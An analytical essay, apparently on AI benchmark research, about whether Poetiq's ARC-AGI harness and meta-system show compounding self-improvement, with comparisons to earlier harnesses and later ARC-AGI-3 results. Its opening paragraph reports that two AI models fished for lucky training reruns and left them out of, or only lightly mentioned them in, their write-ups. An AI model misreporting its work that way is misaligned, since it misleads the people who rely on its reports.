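Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, which is the same error as in the search with 99 useless changes. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns. An improvement process that relied on reports like these could keep useless changes for many rounds. Poetiq could avoid much of this on ARC if it also allows for luck, because a program can check every answer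 against the correct grid.

Newer models did not fully solve the task either, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The AI company Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new methods when it tested AI agents on research. The techniques that worked best resembled ones already in the literature.

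These results are consistent with Poetiq's account of the ARC solver. Programmers had already used similar techniques on ARC, and a meta-system could have combined them in a few hours without inventing anything. But the results make it less likely that a system from 2025 could keep finding better ways to improve itself. A search that only recombines known techniques should produce smaller and smaller gains.

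The evidence is also limited because InnovationEval compares models with one human invention in one area of machine learning, and because training experiments are slower and noisier than tests of a harness. Owen and Bye also note that models have improved very quickly, and that recent ones do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

### A test for compounding improvement

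Rising benchmark scores cannot show that an improver is getting better. Chen and colleagues give an example in which any improver adds 0.1 to the score of one system and 0.8 to the score of another. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one works on the second, the later improver looks eight times as good, although the two are equally effective. Poetiq's scores of 54% and 75% have a similar problem because they come from different base models, puzzles and versions of the code.

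The swap test avoids this by giving an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then scoring the results on new problems. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system that revises its harness, data and model, reports such a test on two copies of one system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is evidence of a better improver, but one comparison cannot show whether the gains are growing.

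To test for compounding, Poetiq could save its meta-system at three stages and have each version build on the same simple harness, with the same base model, development problems and spending limit. The results might look like this:

| Version of the meta-system | Starting harness | Finished harness | Gain | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 40% | 10 points | – |
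| Middle | 30% | 43% | 13 points | +3 points |
| Late | 30% | 48% | 18 points | +5 points |

In this made-up case, the meta-system gets better at improving harnesses, and by a larger amount each time. If the late version reached only 44%, the meta-system would still be improving, but more slowly. If all three versions reached 40%, it would be a useful tool that was not improving. The test would also have to include the cost of producing each version and show that the meta-system, not Poetiq's engineers, made the changes.

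A difference of a few points could easily be luck. Even with 1,000 test problems, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the same version may build a better harness on one run than on another. Running each of three versions five times would take 15 runs, and a convincing result would probably need more versions and several kinds of problem. If the meta-system can adapt to a new problem in hours, Poetiq could do the 15 runs within days.

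## How much of the gain came from Poetiq's method?

Poetiq's solver raised Gemini 3 Pro's verified score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle about 38-fold. The refinement loop may explain the gain, because it lets the model fix its mistakes. But the extra money also paid for more attempts, which would improve the chance of a right answer even without a loop. Gemini 3 Pro may also have been good enough by late 2025 that almost any sensible harness would have raised its score. It may have learned a lot about ARC puzzles in training, which a harness could then help it use.

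The verified test can't separate these explanations because Poetiq's solver changes several things at once, including the prompts, the form of the answer and the use of feedback. But others had already built ARC harnesses from similar parts, and some tested the parts separately.

### Earlier harnesses for ARC

The closest ancestor of Poetiq's solver is a harness that Ryan Greenblatt built in about six days in 2024. As Greenblatt (2024) explained in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the harness had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. It ran them on the examples, picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o their outputs. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised versions. The harness submitted the answers produced most often by the programs that fitted all the examples.

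This scored 50% on 100 of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Greenblatt's smaller version, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize.

Poetiq's solver also writes programs, tests them on the examples, uses feedback from their real outputs and takes a vote. But it makes at most 80 requests per puzzle with eight experts, and can repair a program many times. Greenblatt's harness made only one round of repairs, because writing more programs was probably a better use of money with GPT-4o.

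Jeremy Berman added more rounds in December 2024. In Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, the best programs of each generation become the parents of the next, up to about 500 programs per puzzle. Some prompts combine several parents and include, for each example, at least one parent that solved it. Otherwise, 30 programs that solve the first two examples could crowd out the only one that solves the third. The harness scored 53.6% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moghe and Chin put the cost at about $29 a puzzle.

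SOAR also changes the model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, had open models write 3,000 programs per puzzle and make 3,000 revisions, then fine-tuned the models on the results. They could relabel even wrong programs as training examples, because a program that gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is a correct solution to another puzzle with those outputs.

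SOAR's smallest model, with 7 billion weights, rose from 14% to 36% on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation puzzles after several rounds. A vote among all five models reached 52%. Poetiq's solver uses a similar vote but never changes the model.

In September 2025, Berman switched from Python programs to plain English instructions because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often seemed too complicated to write as neat code. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how Grok-4, a model from xAI, wrote the instructions and other copies of Grok-4 tested them on the examples. This check is less exact than running a program, because the model can make a mistake in following a correct instruction. The harness generated 30 instructions for each puzzle and up to ten revisions. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

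Unlike Poetiq's solver, Eric Pang's harness from the same period keeps a library of programs to carry knowledge from one puzzle to the next. It collected 538 programs by working through the 1,000 public training puzzles. For each new puzzle, it put library programs that did well on the examples into the prompt, so Grok-4 did not have to rediscover an idea such as gravity each time. It needed only about ten requests per puzzle. A results table in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) gives its scores as 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 a puzzle and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97.

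Every main part of Poetiq's solver therefore had a precedent. Poetiq combined the parts economically and used a much stronger base model. If Poetiq's account is right, it also used software to combine them.

### What does feedback add on an equal budget?

A fair test of a refinement loop compares it with a version that gets no feedback but writes just as many programs. Otherwise the loop gets credit for the extra attempts.

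Greenblatt's harness scored 37% before the revisions and 50% after them, but the revisions also added about 3,000 programs. Without revision, the score rose by about three percentage points each time the number of programs doubled. At that rate, about 8,000 programs from the best prompt would have scored around 40%, so feedback accounted for roughly ten points of the gain. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without feedback would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle.

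Berman used 60 training puzzles to compare one generation of 200 programs with four generations of 50. Pourcel and colleagues ran the largest test, in which each of five models either wrote 6,000 programs or wrote 3,000 and made 3,000 revisions.

| Test | Base model | No feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o | About 40% (projected) | 50% | About 10 |
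| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 8.6 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 12.6% | 19.9% | 7.2 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 12.9% | 25.3% | 12.4 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 72B | 18.5% | 25.6% | 7.1 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Mistral Large 2 | 19.8% | 26.3% | 6.5 |

Berman's gain is only three puzzles out of 60 and could easily be luck. The SOAR results are more convincing because all five models improved on a set of 400 puzzles.

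All of these tests used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 or training puzzles. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes the roughly three months that Lewis Hemens and a colleague spent trying to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. With small open models, repairing programs never beat writing new ones for the same number of attempts. Pourcel told them that even on ARC-AGI-1, repair had needed models with more than 14 billion weights, though this is hard to reconcile with the gains of the two smallest models in the table.

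The difficulty of the puzzles was probably a large part of the problem. To prepare training data, the pair also had much stronger models write programs, but those models produced fully correct ones for only eight of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. Feedback can fix a nearly correct program, but it does little for one based on the wrong idea.

Gemini 3 Pro could already solve 31% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so it was much better placed to use feedback than those small models. If the loop helped it about as much as it helped the models in the table, feedback would account for roughly 5 to 12 of Poetiq's 23 points. It could also account for less, since the score hardly changed when Moghe and Chin switched off feedback in their own harness.

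Prompts are also part of the method. Greenblatt's improvements to the prompt raised the score from 25% to 30% with 1,024 programs per puzzle. Berman found that the wording of the reasoning instructions made little difference with the best models of 2024, while the choice of worked example mattered more. Poetiq's prompts differ from ARC Prize's, so some of the 23 points may come from describing the task better.

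### What could the extra money buy without a loop?

ARC Prize argued in its analysis of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, that each doubling of computation should keep adding about the same number of points to accuracy, as long as something outside the model can check the answers. Greenblatt's three points per doubling is an example.

Poetiq's 38-fold increase in spending is a little over five doublings. At Greenblatt's rate, writing more programs and checking them, without any repairs, would have raised the score to about

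31 + 3 × log₂(38) ≈ 47

That would leave about seven points for feedback, which is within the range above. But the rate comes from a different model on an easier benchmark, so the true figure could be far from 47%.

How much repetition helps depends on how a model fails. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro always solves the same 31% of the puzzles and never solves any others. Running it 38 times would change nothing. Now suppose it always solves 20% of the puzzles and has a 25% chance on another 44%. Its average score is again

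20% + 0.25 × 44% = 31%

but over 38 runs, the right answer to an uncertain puzzle would turn up nine or ten times. If the wrong answers were all different, a simple vote would find nearly all the right ones, and the score would be about 64%. The published 31% fits both cases. In one of them, repetition is useless, and in the other it beats Poetiq.

Comparing Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Deep Think comes closest to testing how much its method contributed. Deep Think belongs to the same family of models and scored 45% at about two and a half times Poetiq's cost. That is 14 points above Gemini 3 Pro, so Google got more than half of Poetiq's gain by running its own system for longer. On this comparison, Poetiq's method added at most about nine points.

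Deep Think isn't a clean control, because long reasoning can contain its own refinement loop. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 detects that a solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and looks for alternatives. In that kind of loop, though, the model has to detect its own mistakes.

Money can also pay for using several different models. SOAR's best single model scored 45.5%, while a vote among all five scored 52%, which suggests that different models solve different puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that a harness combining several models scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.90 a puzzle. Poetiq's experts all call the same model, so they lack this variety.

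### How much depends on the base model?

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% with Poetiq's harness, so the model's ability alone cannot explain the difference. But differences between base models distort comparisons with earlier harnesses. Berman's 2025 harness, which used Grok-4, scored about 25 points less than Poetiq's, and Grok-4 alone scored 16%, 15 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Much of Poetiq's apparent lead over Berman therefore came from Google's work on the model.

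How much a harness adds can also depend on the base model. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a February 2026 experiment that used the same framework and prompts with three models. The harness starts with a program that returns the input unchanged. It repeatedly picks an earlier program, favouring the better ones, and has the LLM change it. It shows the LLM which cells were wrong and requires it to explain the rule in words before writing code. It sometimes prompts for a small correction and sometimes for a completely new idea, and a quarter of the changes combine three earlier programs. The harness stops when two programs score well enough, or after 16 rounds.

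Imbue took its first ideas for prompts from Poetiq, but it chooses answers by scoring each program, whereas Poetiq's experts vote. Accuracy on the examples counts for 90% of the score, a model's judgment of whether the program will work on the test input for 7%, and the simplicity of the code for 3%.

The model's judgment is meant to catch programs that fit the examples but fail on the test inputs. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, all three examples have a red dividing line with the pattern to copy on its left, but one test input has a green line with the pattern on its right.

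The table compares harnesses by their gain in points and by the share of the base model's failures that they removed:

share removed = (score with harness − score alone) ÷ (100 − score alone)

| Harness | Base model | Alone | With harness | Gain in points | Failures removed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | Grok-4 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 12% | $3.97 |
| Berman | Grok-4 | 16% | 29.4% | 13.4 | 16% | $30.40 |
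| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | 23 | 33% | $30.57 |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 25% | $2.67 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 42% | $2.42 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 59% | $8.71 |

Imbue's scores are from the public puzzles, and the others are from the semi-private set. Imbue applied for a semi-private test but learned that evaluation of new community submissions was on hold.

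The same harness removes a steadily larger share of failures as the base model gets stronger. This supports the idea that Poetiq's harness looked better with Gemini 3 Pro than it would have with Grok-4. But Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored lower than Grok-4 without a harness, gained much more from Imbue's harness than Grok-4 did from Pang's or Berman's, and Imbue spent less per puzzle than either of them. Unless familiarity with the public puzzles explains the difference, harnesses themselves had improved within a few months.

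Imbue's result with Gemini 3 Flash is the closest comparison to Poetiq's with Gemini 3 Pro, since the two models started at similar scores, 34% and 31%. Imbue's harness gained slightly more at about a thirteenth of the cost. The comparison favors Imbue, because Flash is a cheaper model and Imbue could learn from Poetiq's published work. Still, it shows that a gain of more than 20 points was not unique to Poetiq, and that a different design could achieve it for a few dollars a puzzle.

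### Would a simpler harness do as well?

Imbue's harness is no simpler than Poetiq's. Moghe and Chin tested simpler harnesses on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with DeepSeek V3.2's built-in reasoning turned off.

| Design | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.5% | – |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 30.0% | – |
| Five explorers describe the pattern, then another agent writes programs | 57.5% | $0.25 |
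| The same, but the agent can send out new explorers when a program fails | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The simple idea of describing the pattern in words before writing code, together with a handful of extra calls, raised the score 27.5 points above that of step-by-step reasoning. The number of explorers had the largest effect on the score. Removing a scratchpad in which the programming agent could think lowered the score by 5.75 points.

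The last design makes better use of feedback. A failed program can prompt a fresh look at the puzzle, which may uncover a different rule, while an ordinary repair tends to keep the original idea. About three quarters of the puzzles that only this design solved involved such a fresh look. Poetiq's solver also produces fresh ideas by starting several experts separately, but it does so whether or not earlier ideas have failed.

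These gains are larger than Poetiq's, but they come from an easier benchmark and a model that did not reason by default. Step-by-step reasoning alone nearly doubled DeepSeek's score. Gemini 3 Pro already reasons before it answers, so a harness that mainly adds reasoning would help it less. Moghe and Chin's results make it likely that a simple harness could get part of Poetiq's gain, but they don't show how much.

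### What if the model already knew ARC?

Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted. This is strong evidence that it learned from ARC material, because nothing in a grid of digits links 3 with green.

A hidden test set does not fully protect against this. ARC Prize points out that a model can gain an advantage without having seen the hidden puzzles if they are similar enough to the public ones. It could learn from the public puzzles what kinds of rules their designers like, and then do better on the hidden ones than its general reasoning ability would allow. ARC Prize believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but cannot tell whether the companies intend it.

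This is a serious problem for anyone who uses 54% to measure how well the system handles new tasks. It matters less for the 23-point gain. If familiarity with ARC added ten points to Gemini 3 Pro's score both with and without the harness, the difference between the two scores would be unaffected.

They may not cancel exactly, because a harness can amplify a model's partial knowledge. Suppose a puzzle uses a kind of rule common in ARC. A model that has learned this kind of rule has a 25% chance of solving the puzzle in one attempt, and a model that hasn't has a 2% chance. Eight independent experts then vote, and two correct answers are enough to win.

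| | One attempt | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows ARC | 25% | 63% |
| Model that doesn't | 2% | 1% |

On this puzzle, the harness adds 38 points for the model whose training covered ARC and none for the other model. Part of Poetiq's gain could therefore depend on ARC data in Gemini 3 Pro's training. Equal gains in a field that the model's training covered less would be better evidence for the method.

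### Is the solver too specific to ARC?

According to The Decoder, the critic who objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC also doubted that the approach would work in real applications. Poetiq replied that the meta-system, unlike the solver, is meant for general use.

Greenblatt made a similar point in 2024, warning that a lot of work on getting a model to do well on ARC might not help with more realistic tasks. Chollet and colleagues also describe the harnesses they have seen as specific to one domain, and note that building ways to check answers is expensive, specialised work.

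Berman doubted that the approach could extend to open-ended problems, which, unlike ARC puzzles, do not come with solved examples. If an LLM judges whether an argument is sound, it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the argument. In areas such as programming, where tests can catch errors, much of the loop should carry over even if the prompts do not. Imbue built its evolution software to improve the prompts of a code-checking tool and only later applied it to ARC, so at least the search part of such a harness need not be specific to puzzles.

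The earlier harnesses weaken the ARC result as evidence for the meta-system, because a capable programmer could have built something similar by hand from published ideas. Greenblatt needed about six days, and Poetiq says its software adapted to ARC in hours. If so, the meta-system saved perhaps a week or two of a skilled person's work on ARC. That would be valuable to a company with many different problems, but only if the meta-system also saves time on problems that have no published method.

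### The missing comparison

The most useful missing result is Gemini 3 Pro's score when it has the same $30.57 a puzzle to spend. Two extra tests would separate most of the explanations:

| Version | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary test | $0.81 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, many direct answers and a vote | About $30 | Unknown |
| Poetiq's prompts, many programs checked against the examples but never repaired | About $30 | Unknown |
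| Poetiq's full solver | $30.57 | 54% |

The difference in score between the ordinary test and the vote would measure the effect of repetition. The next version would add Poetiq's prompts and programs that a computer can check, and the last would add feedback. If the version without feedback also scored about 54%, the refinement loop would have contributed little, although Poetiq would still deserve credit for the rest of the harness.

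An outside researcher could run both tests. The published settings let anyone switch from eight experts making up to ten attempts each to about 40 experts making one attempt each. On the 120 public puzzles, both tests would cost about $7,300 in total, plus the cost of running the full solver on the same puzzles.

One run of each version might not show whether feedback made a difference, because a seven-point effect on 120 puzzles would be hard to tell from luck. The researcher would probably have to run each version several times.

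## Did the advantage survive newer models?

When Poetiq announced its funding on 29 January 2026, it no longer held the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version of GPT-5.2, led with 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle, while Poetiq had 54.0% at $30.57. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) includes a copy of ARC Prize's leaderboard from 3 February that shows both results. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same score and cost for GPT-5.2 Pro.

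A gap of 0.2 points is about a quarter of one puzzle, so the two systems were about equally accurate. (Fractions are possible because a puzzle with several test inputs can earn partial credit.) But GPT-5.2 Pro cost about half as much, which took Poetiq's verified system off the Pareto frontier.

### The scores that followed

All the scores in this table are from the semi-private set, except that the source for Claude Opus 4.6 does not specify the set.

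| Date | System | Added harness? | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 54.0% | $30.57 | $56.61 |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | No | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| 3 February 2026 | Land's harness with three models | Yes | 72.9% | $38.99 | $53.48 |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 68.8% | $3.64 | $5.29 |
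| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | No | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No | 90.4% | – | – |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a weak source, a news summary listed by the startup database Parsers VC. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives a slightly different score of 69.2% and says that a refined GPT-5.2 system, which scored 72.9%, cost roughly 11 times as much per task. That system is evidently Land's, and a cost of $3.64 per task for Opus 4.6 fits the ratio. Opus 4.6 therefore scored about 15 points higher than Poetiq's verified system at about an eighth of the cost.

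Google improved even faster. In December, Poetiq beat a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think by nine points. By Imbue's figures, the February version scored about 31 points higher than Poetiq and cost less than half as much.

GPT-5.5 reached a self-reported 85.0% in April, according to the AI directory There's An AI For That. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4%, the highest score on record from ARC Prize itself. ARC Prize called that result competitive with earlier leaders but did not call it a record, so another model may already have scored slightly higher. The best models of late 2026 could solve at least nine in ten of these puzzles without a harness like Poetiq's.

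The only harness in the table after Poetiq's is the multi-model system that reached 72.9%. Land, an independent researcher, submitted it on 15 December 2025. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some requests present the puzzle as text, others present it as a slightly distorted picture, and others ask for a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates, and each copy picks two answers. They can choose a correct answer that appears only once among the candidates, which a simple vote would discard.

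Land's harness scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2 X-High alone, at about 20 times the cost. So a harness could still add about as much to newer models as Poetiq's had added to Gemini 3 Pro. But Opus 4.6 came out two days after ARC Prize announced Land's result and got within about four points of it for less than a tenth of the cost. Deep Think passed Land's score later that month.

The verified scores may understate how well harnesses performed. Imbue scored 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on the public set, because ARC Prize had paused its tests of new community submissions. Confluence Lab reported 97.9% at $11.77 a puzzle in the same week, also on the public set. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 88.1% on those puzzles, so the top public scores still came from systems built around a model.

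### How a model can take over a harness's work

Software such as Poetiq's sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer sees the request and the reply, and the model maker controls the processing in between. If the model maker has the model test and revise its answers before replying, a customer gets some of the benefit of a refinement loop from a single request.

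Training can produce this habit even if nobody writes an instruction to check. Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its attempts at a set of problems, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 30% of the others. Out of 100 attempts, 12 succeed with a check and 24 succeed without one, so a third of the successful attempts include a check. If the company trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts, the next version will check about 33% of the time. Three more rounds would raise that to 50%, 67% and then 80%. For the same reason, reinforcement learning favours habits that lead to correct answers.

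A model maker can also supply ordinary software on its own computers, such as a secure place for the model to run code. Land used this feature of GPT-5.2 for some candidate answers. In a single request, the model wrote a program, ran it and revised it based on the output, which is very close to what one of Poetiq's experts does. ARC Prize's test of Land's harness could not use the feature, because OpenAI switches it off for customers who require that it keep none of their data.

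Land also found that adding iterative refinement made the harness worse, because later attempts stuck too closely to early ideas. Greenblatt and SOAR found the opposite with weaker models. This is probably because a model that has already revised its answer several times before replying gains less from being asked to revise it again.

Office work shows signs of the same change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 took more turns per task than Opus 4.5 because it checked and refined its work more. It also looked at images of its own output more often and used 30–60% more tokens. Customers therefore still pay for self-checking, but through the price of the model's reasoning rather than the number of requests.

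### The "behind the API" prediction

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general harness improvements would eventually move "behind the API" of commercial models. It expected the highest accuracy on particular tasks to still depend on knowledge and checks that outside developers add.

The first part of the prediction came true within about two months, when models without an added harness did far better than Poetiq's verified system at a much lower price. The scores alone do not prove that the models had absorbed a harness's methods, though. Better general reasoning would also raise them, and so would more ARC material in the training data, which ARC Prize already suspected in Gemini 3. Land's use of GPT-5.2 is more direct evidence, because the write-run-revise loop ran on OpenAI's side of the API.

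The second part is harder to judge on ARC-AGI-2. The harnesses with the best public scores support it, but a model that solves 90% of the puzzles leaves little room for specialised additions to improve the score. ARC Prize's next benchmark initially left much more room for improvement.

### A benchmark of games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark contains hundreds of turn-based games with thousands of levels, which a team of game designers made by hand. The player sees a grid, takes an action and sees what changes. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both.

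A harness like Poetiq's solver would not work here, because the games come without solved examples. But every action adds to a record of what happened. A harness can have the model write a program that predicts the next grid, then run it on the whole record to find wrong predictions. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to test plans before making a move.

This is especially useful because a system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, as well as on how many levels it completes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40, an AI system that takes 80 loses credit even if it finishes the level. Only moves in the real game count, so a system can simulate a thousand moves in its own program without adding to its total, although it still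 has to pay for the computing.

The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so matching it is harder than matching everyone who tried.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize put frontier AI's score at 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had by then scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at inferring a rule from examples carried over poorly to games where the player has to find the evidence.

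Within months, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% on 24 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. In it, the model selects which notes to carry forward through a game and has to rely on them later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of the model maker's API. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

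ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning settings, three of which are below. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

At the max setting, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Poetiq's solver had added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score but multiplied the cost by 38. The new harness probably cut the cost because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to work everything out again. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

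With the Provider Adapter and the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

These results support the "behind the API" prediction, since the software that made the difference belongs to OpenAI and is available to its customers. Unexpectedly, that software manages the model's memory rather than checking its answers. Other harness features could also move to the model makers' side, because they too are useful for almost any long task.

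The benchmark's rules also favour the model makers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that harnesses are off limits if developers made them to solve the benchmark or built in knowledge of its format, but that general API settings available to every customer are acceptable. OpenAI had complained, in effect, that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from a test without such settings, and it claimed that the model beat Opus 5's 30.2% with two of them switched on. Under these rules, a harness feature counts as part of the model once the model maker offers it to everyone, but an outside company's ARC solver would never count.

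ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for fighting, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what it saw. This challenges Poetiq more than a better score would, because Astra wrote software for a game while playing it, whereas Poetiq says its meta-system writes software for a type of problem in advance.

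### What outside harnesses added, on public games

Outside developers have also reported near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but only on its 25 public games. Anyone can play and study those games, then adjust a harness until it wins.

The best-known claim is in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its harness saves each grid to a text file and logs the game. Claude Opus 5 can search the log, write scripts and test ideas before it commits to a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games and completed every level.

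Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's "current 30.16% score" and concludes that a model without a harness leaves a lot of intelligence unused. But the 30.16% comes from the semi-private games, so the 70-point difference reflects both the harness and the different games. A fair comparison would use Opus 5's score without the harness on the 25 games Strands Agents used. Strands Agents also describes the harness as the one its customers use every day, although the published code includes parts written for these games, such as a prompt that lists the format of the games' moves.

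ARC Prize lists several similar results on its page for outside developers, all self-reported:

| Harness | Date (2026) | Score on public games | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | 18 June | 20.5% | $774 |
| NOOA | 9 July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

ARC Prize's own entry on the page is a good reason to be careful with such scores, which can reflect what a harness's developers know about the public games. In April, ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into a harness and reached 95.3% on those games, while the best models were still below 1% on the hidden ones.

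The entry called baseline1 is more informative because its developer tested it with several models. It has a coding agent write a program that models the game, check the program against the record of the game so far, and use it to plan. In May, Rodionov (2026) reported in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that the same harness scored 41% with GPT-5.4, completing eight of the 25 games, and 58% with GPT-5.5, completing 15.

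A July 2026 comparison of four versions of this kind of agent separated the two effects further. The simplest version kept its understanding of the game in written notes. Two others had to write a program, one with prompts to keep the program simple. The most elaborate had to write a program that reproduced every recorded move exactly. All four scored higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, and the better model often mattered more than the version. The version with exact checks always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computing. With GPT-5.5, written notes worked better than a program without those checks.

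With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, even the version with written notes completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The elaborate checks were no longer necessary, though they still helped the model succeed at lower reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so they may have been in its training data.

ARC Prize's Kaggle contest is a better test in this respect because it ranks entries on hidden games. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize, which ran to 30 June, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team kept the harness light and found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The team credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model pictures of the game. The third-placed entrant built an elaborate system for generating and choosing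 between moves, but got their best score with all of it turned off. They also found that results on the public games were a poor predictor of the contest ranking.

### Does a harness expire, or move to the next model?

Poetiq's critics could take this as evidence that a harness keeps a lead for only a few months. Poetiq's system had the top verified score in early December and had lost it by January. Land's harness lost its lead within the month. A customer who paid $30 a puzzle for Poetiq's accuracy in December could have waited until February and paid $3.64 a puzzle for higher accuracy.

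Fischer's argument for harnesses, however, implies that a customer who keeps the harness and swaps in the new model will be ahead again. Poetiq did this with GPT-5.2 within weeks and has since reported gains on GPT-5.5. Imbue's harness improved three quite different models with the same prompts. Poetiq changed its prompts and code to reach 75%, but The Decoder reported that the company said it had made no adjustments specific to GPT-5.2. The meta-system would be useful here if it can make such changes by itself.

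Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things:

lead = score of the harness with the old model − score of the new model alone

gain = score of the harness with the new model − score of the new model alone

In January 2026, Poetiq's verified score of 54.0% was 0.2 points below GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2%. Its gain on GPT-5.2 X-High is less certain, because the model scored 75% with Poetiq's harness on public puzzles and 52.9% without it on semi-private ones. If the 75% fell by seven points on semi-private puzzles, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro, the gain would be about 15 points. Poetiq therefore probably still had something useful to sell, even though it had lost its lead.

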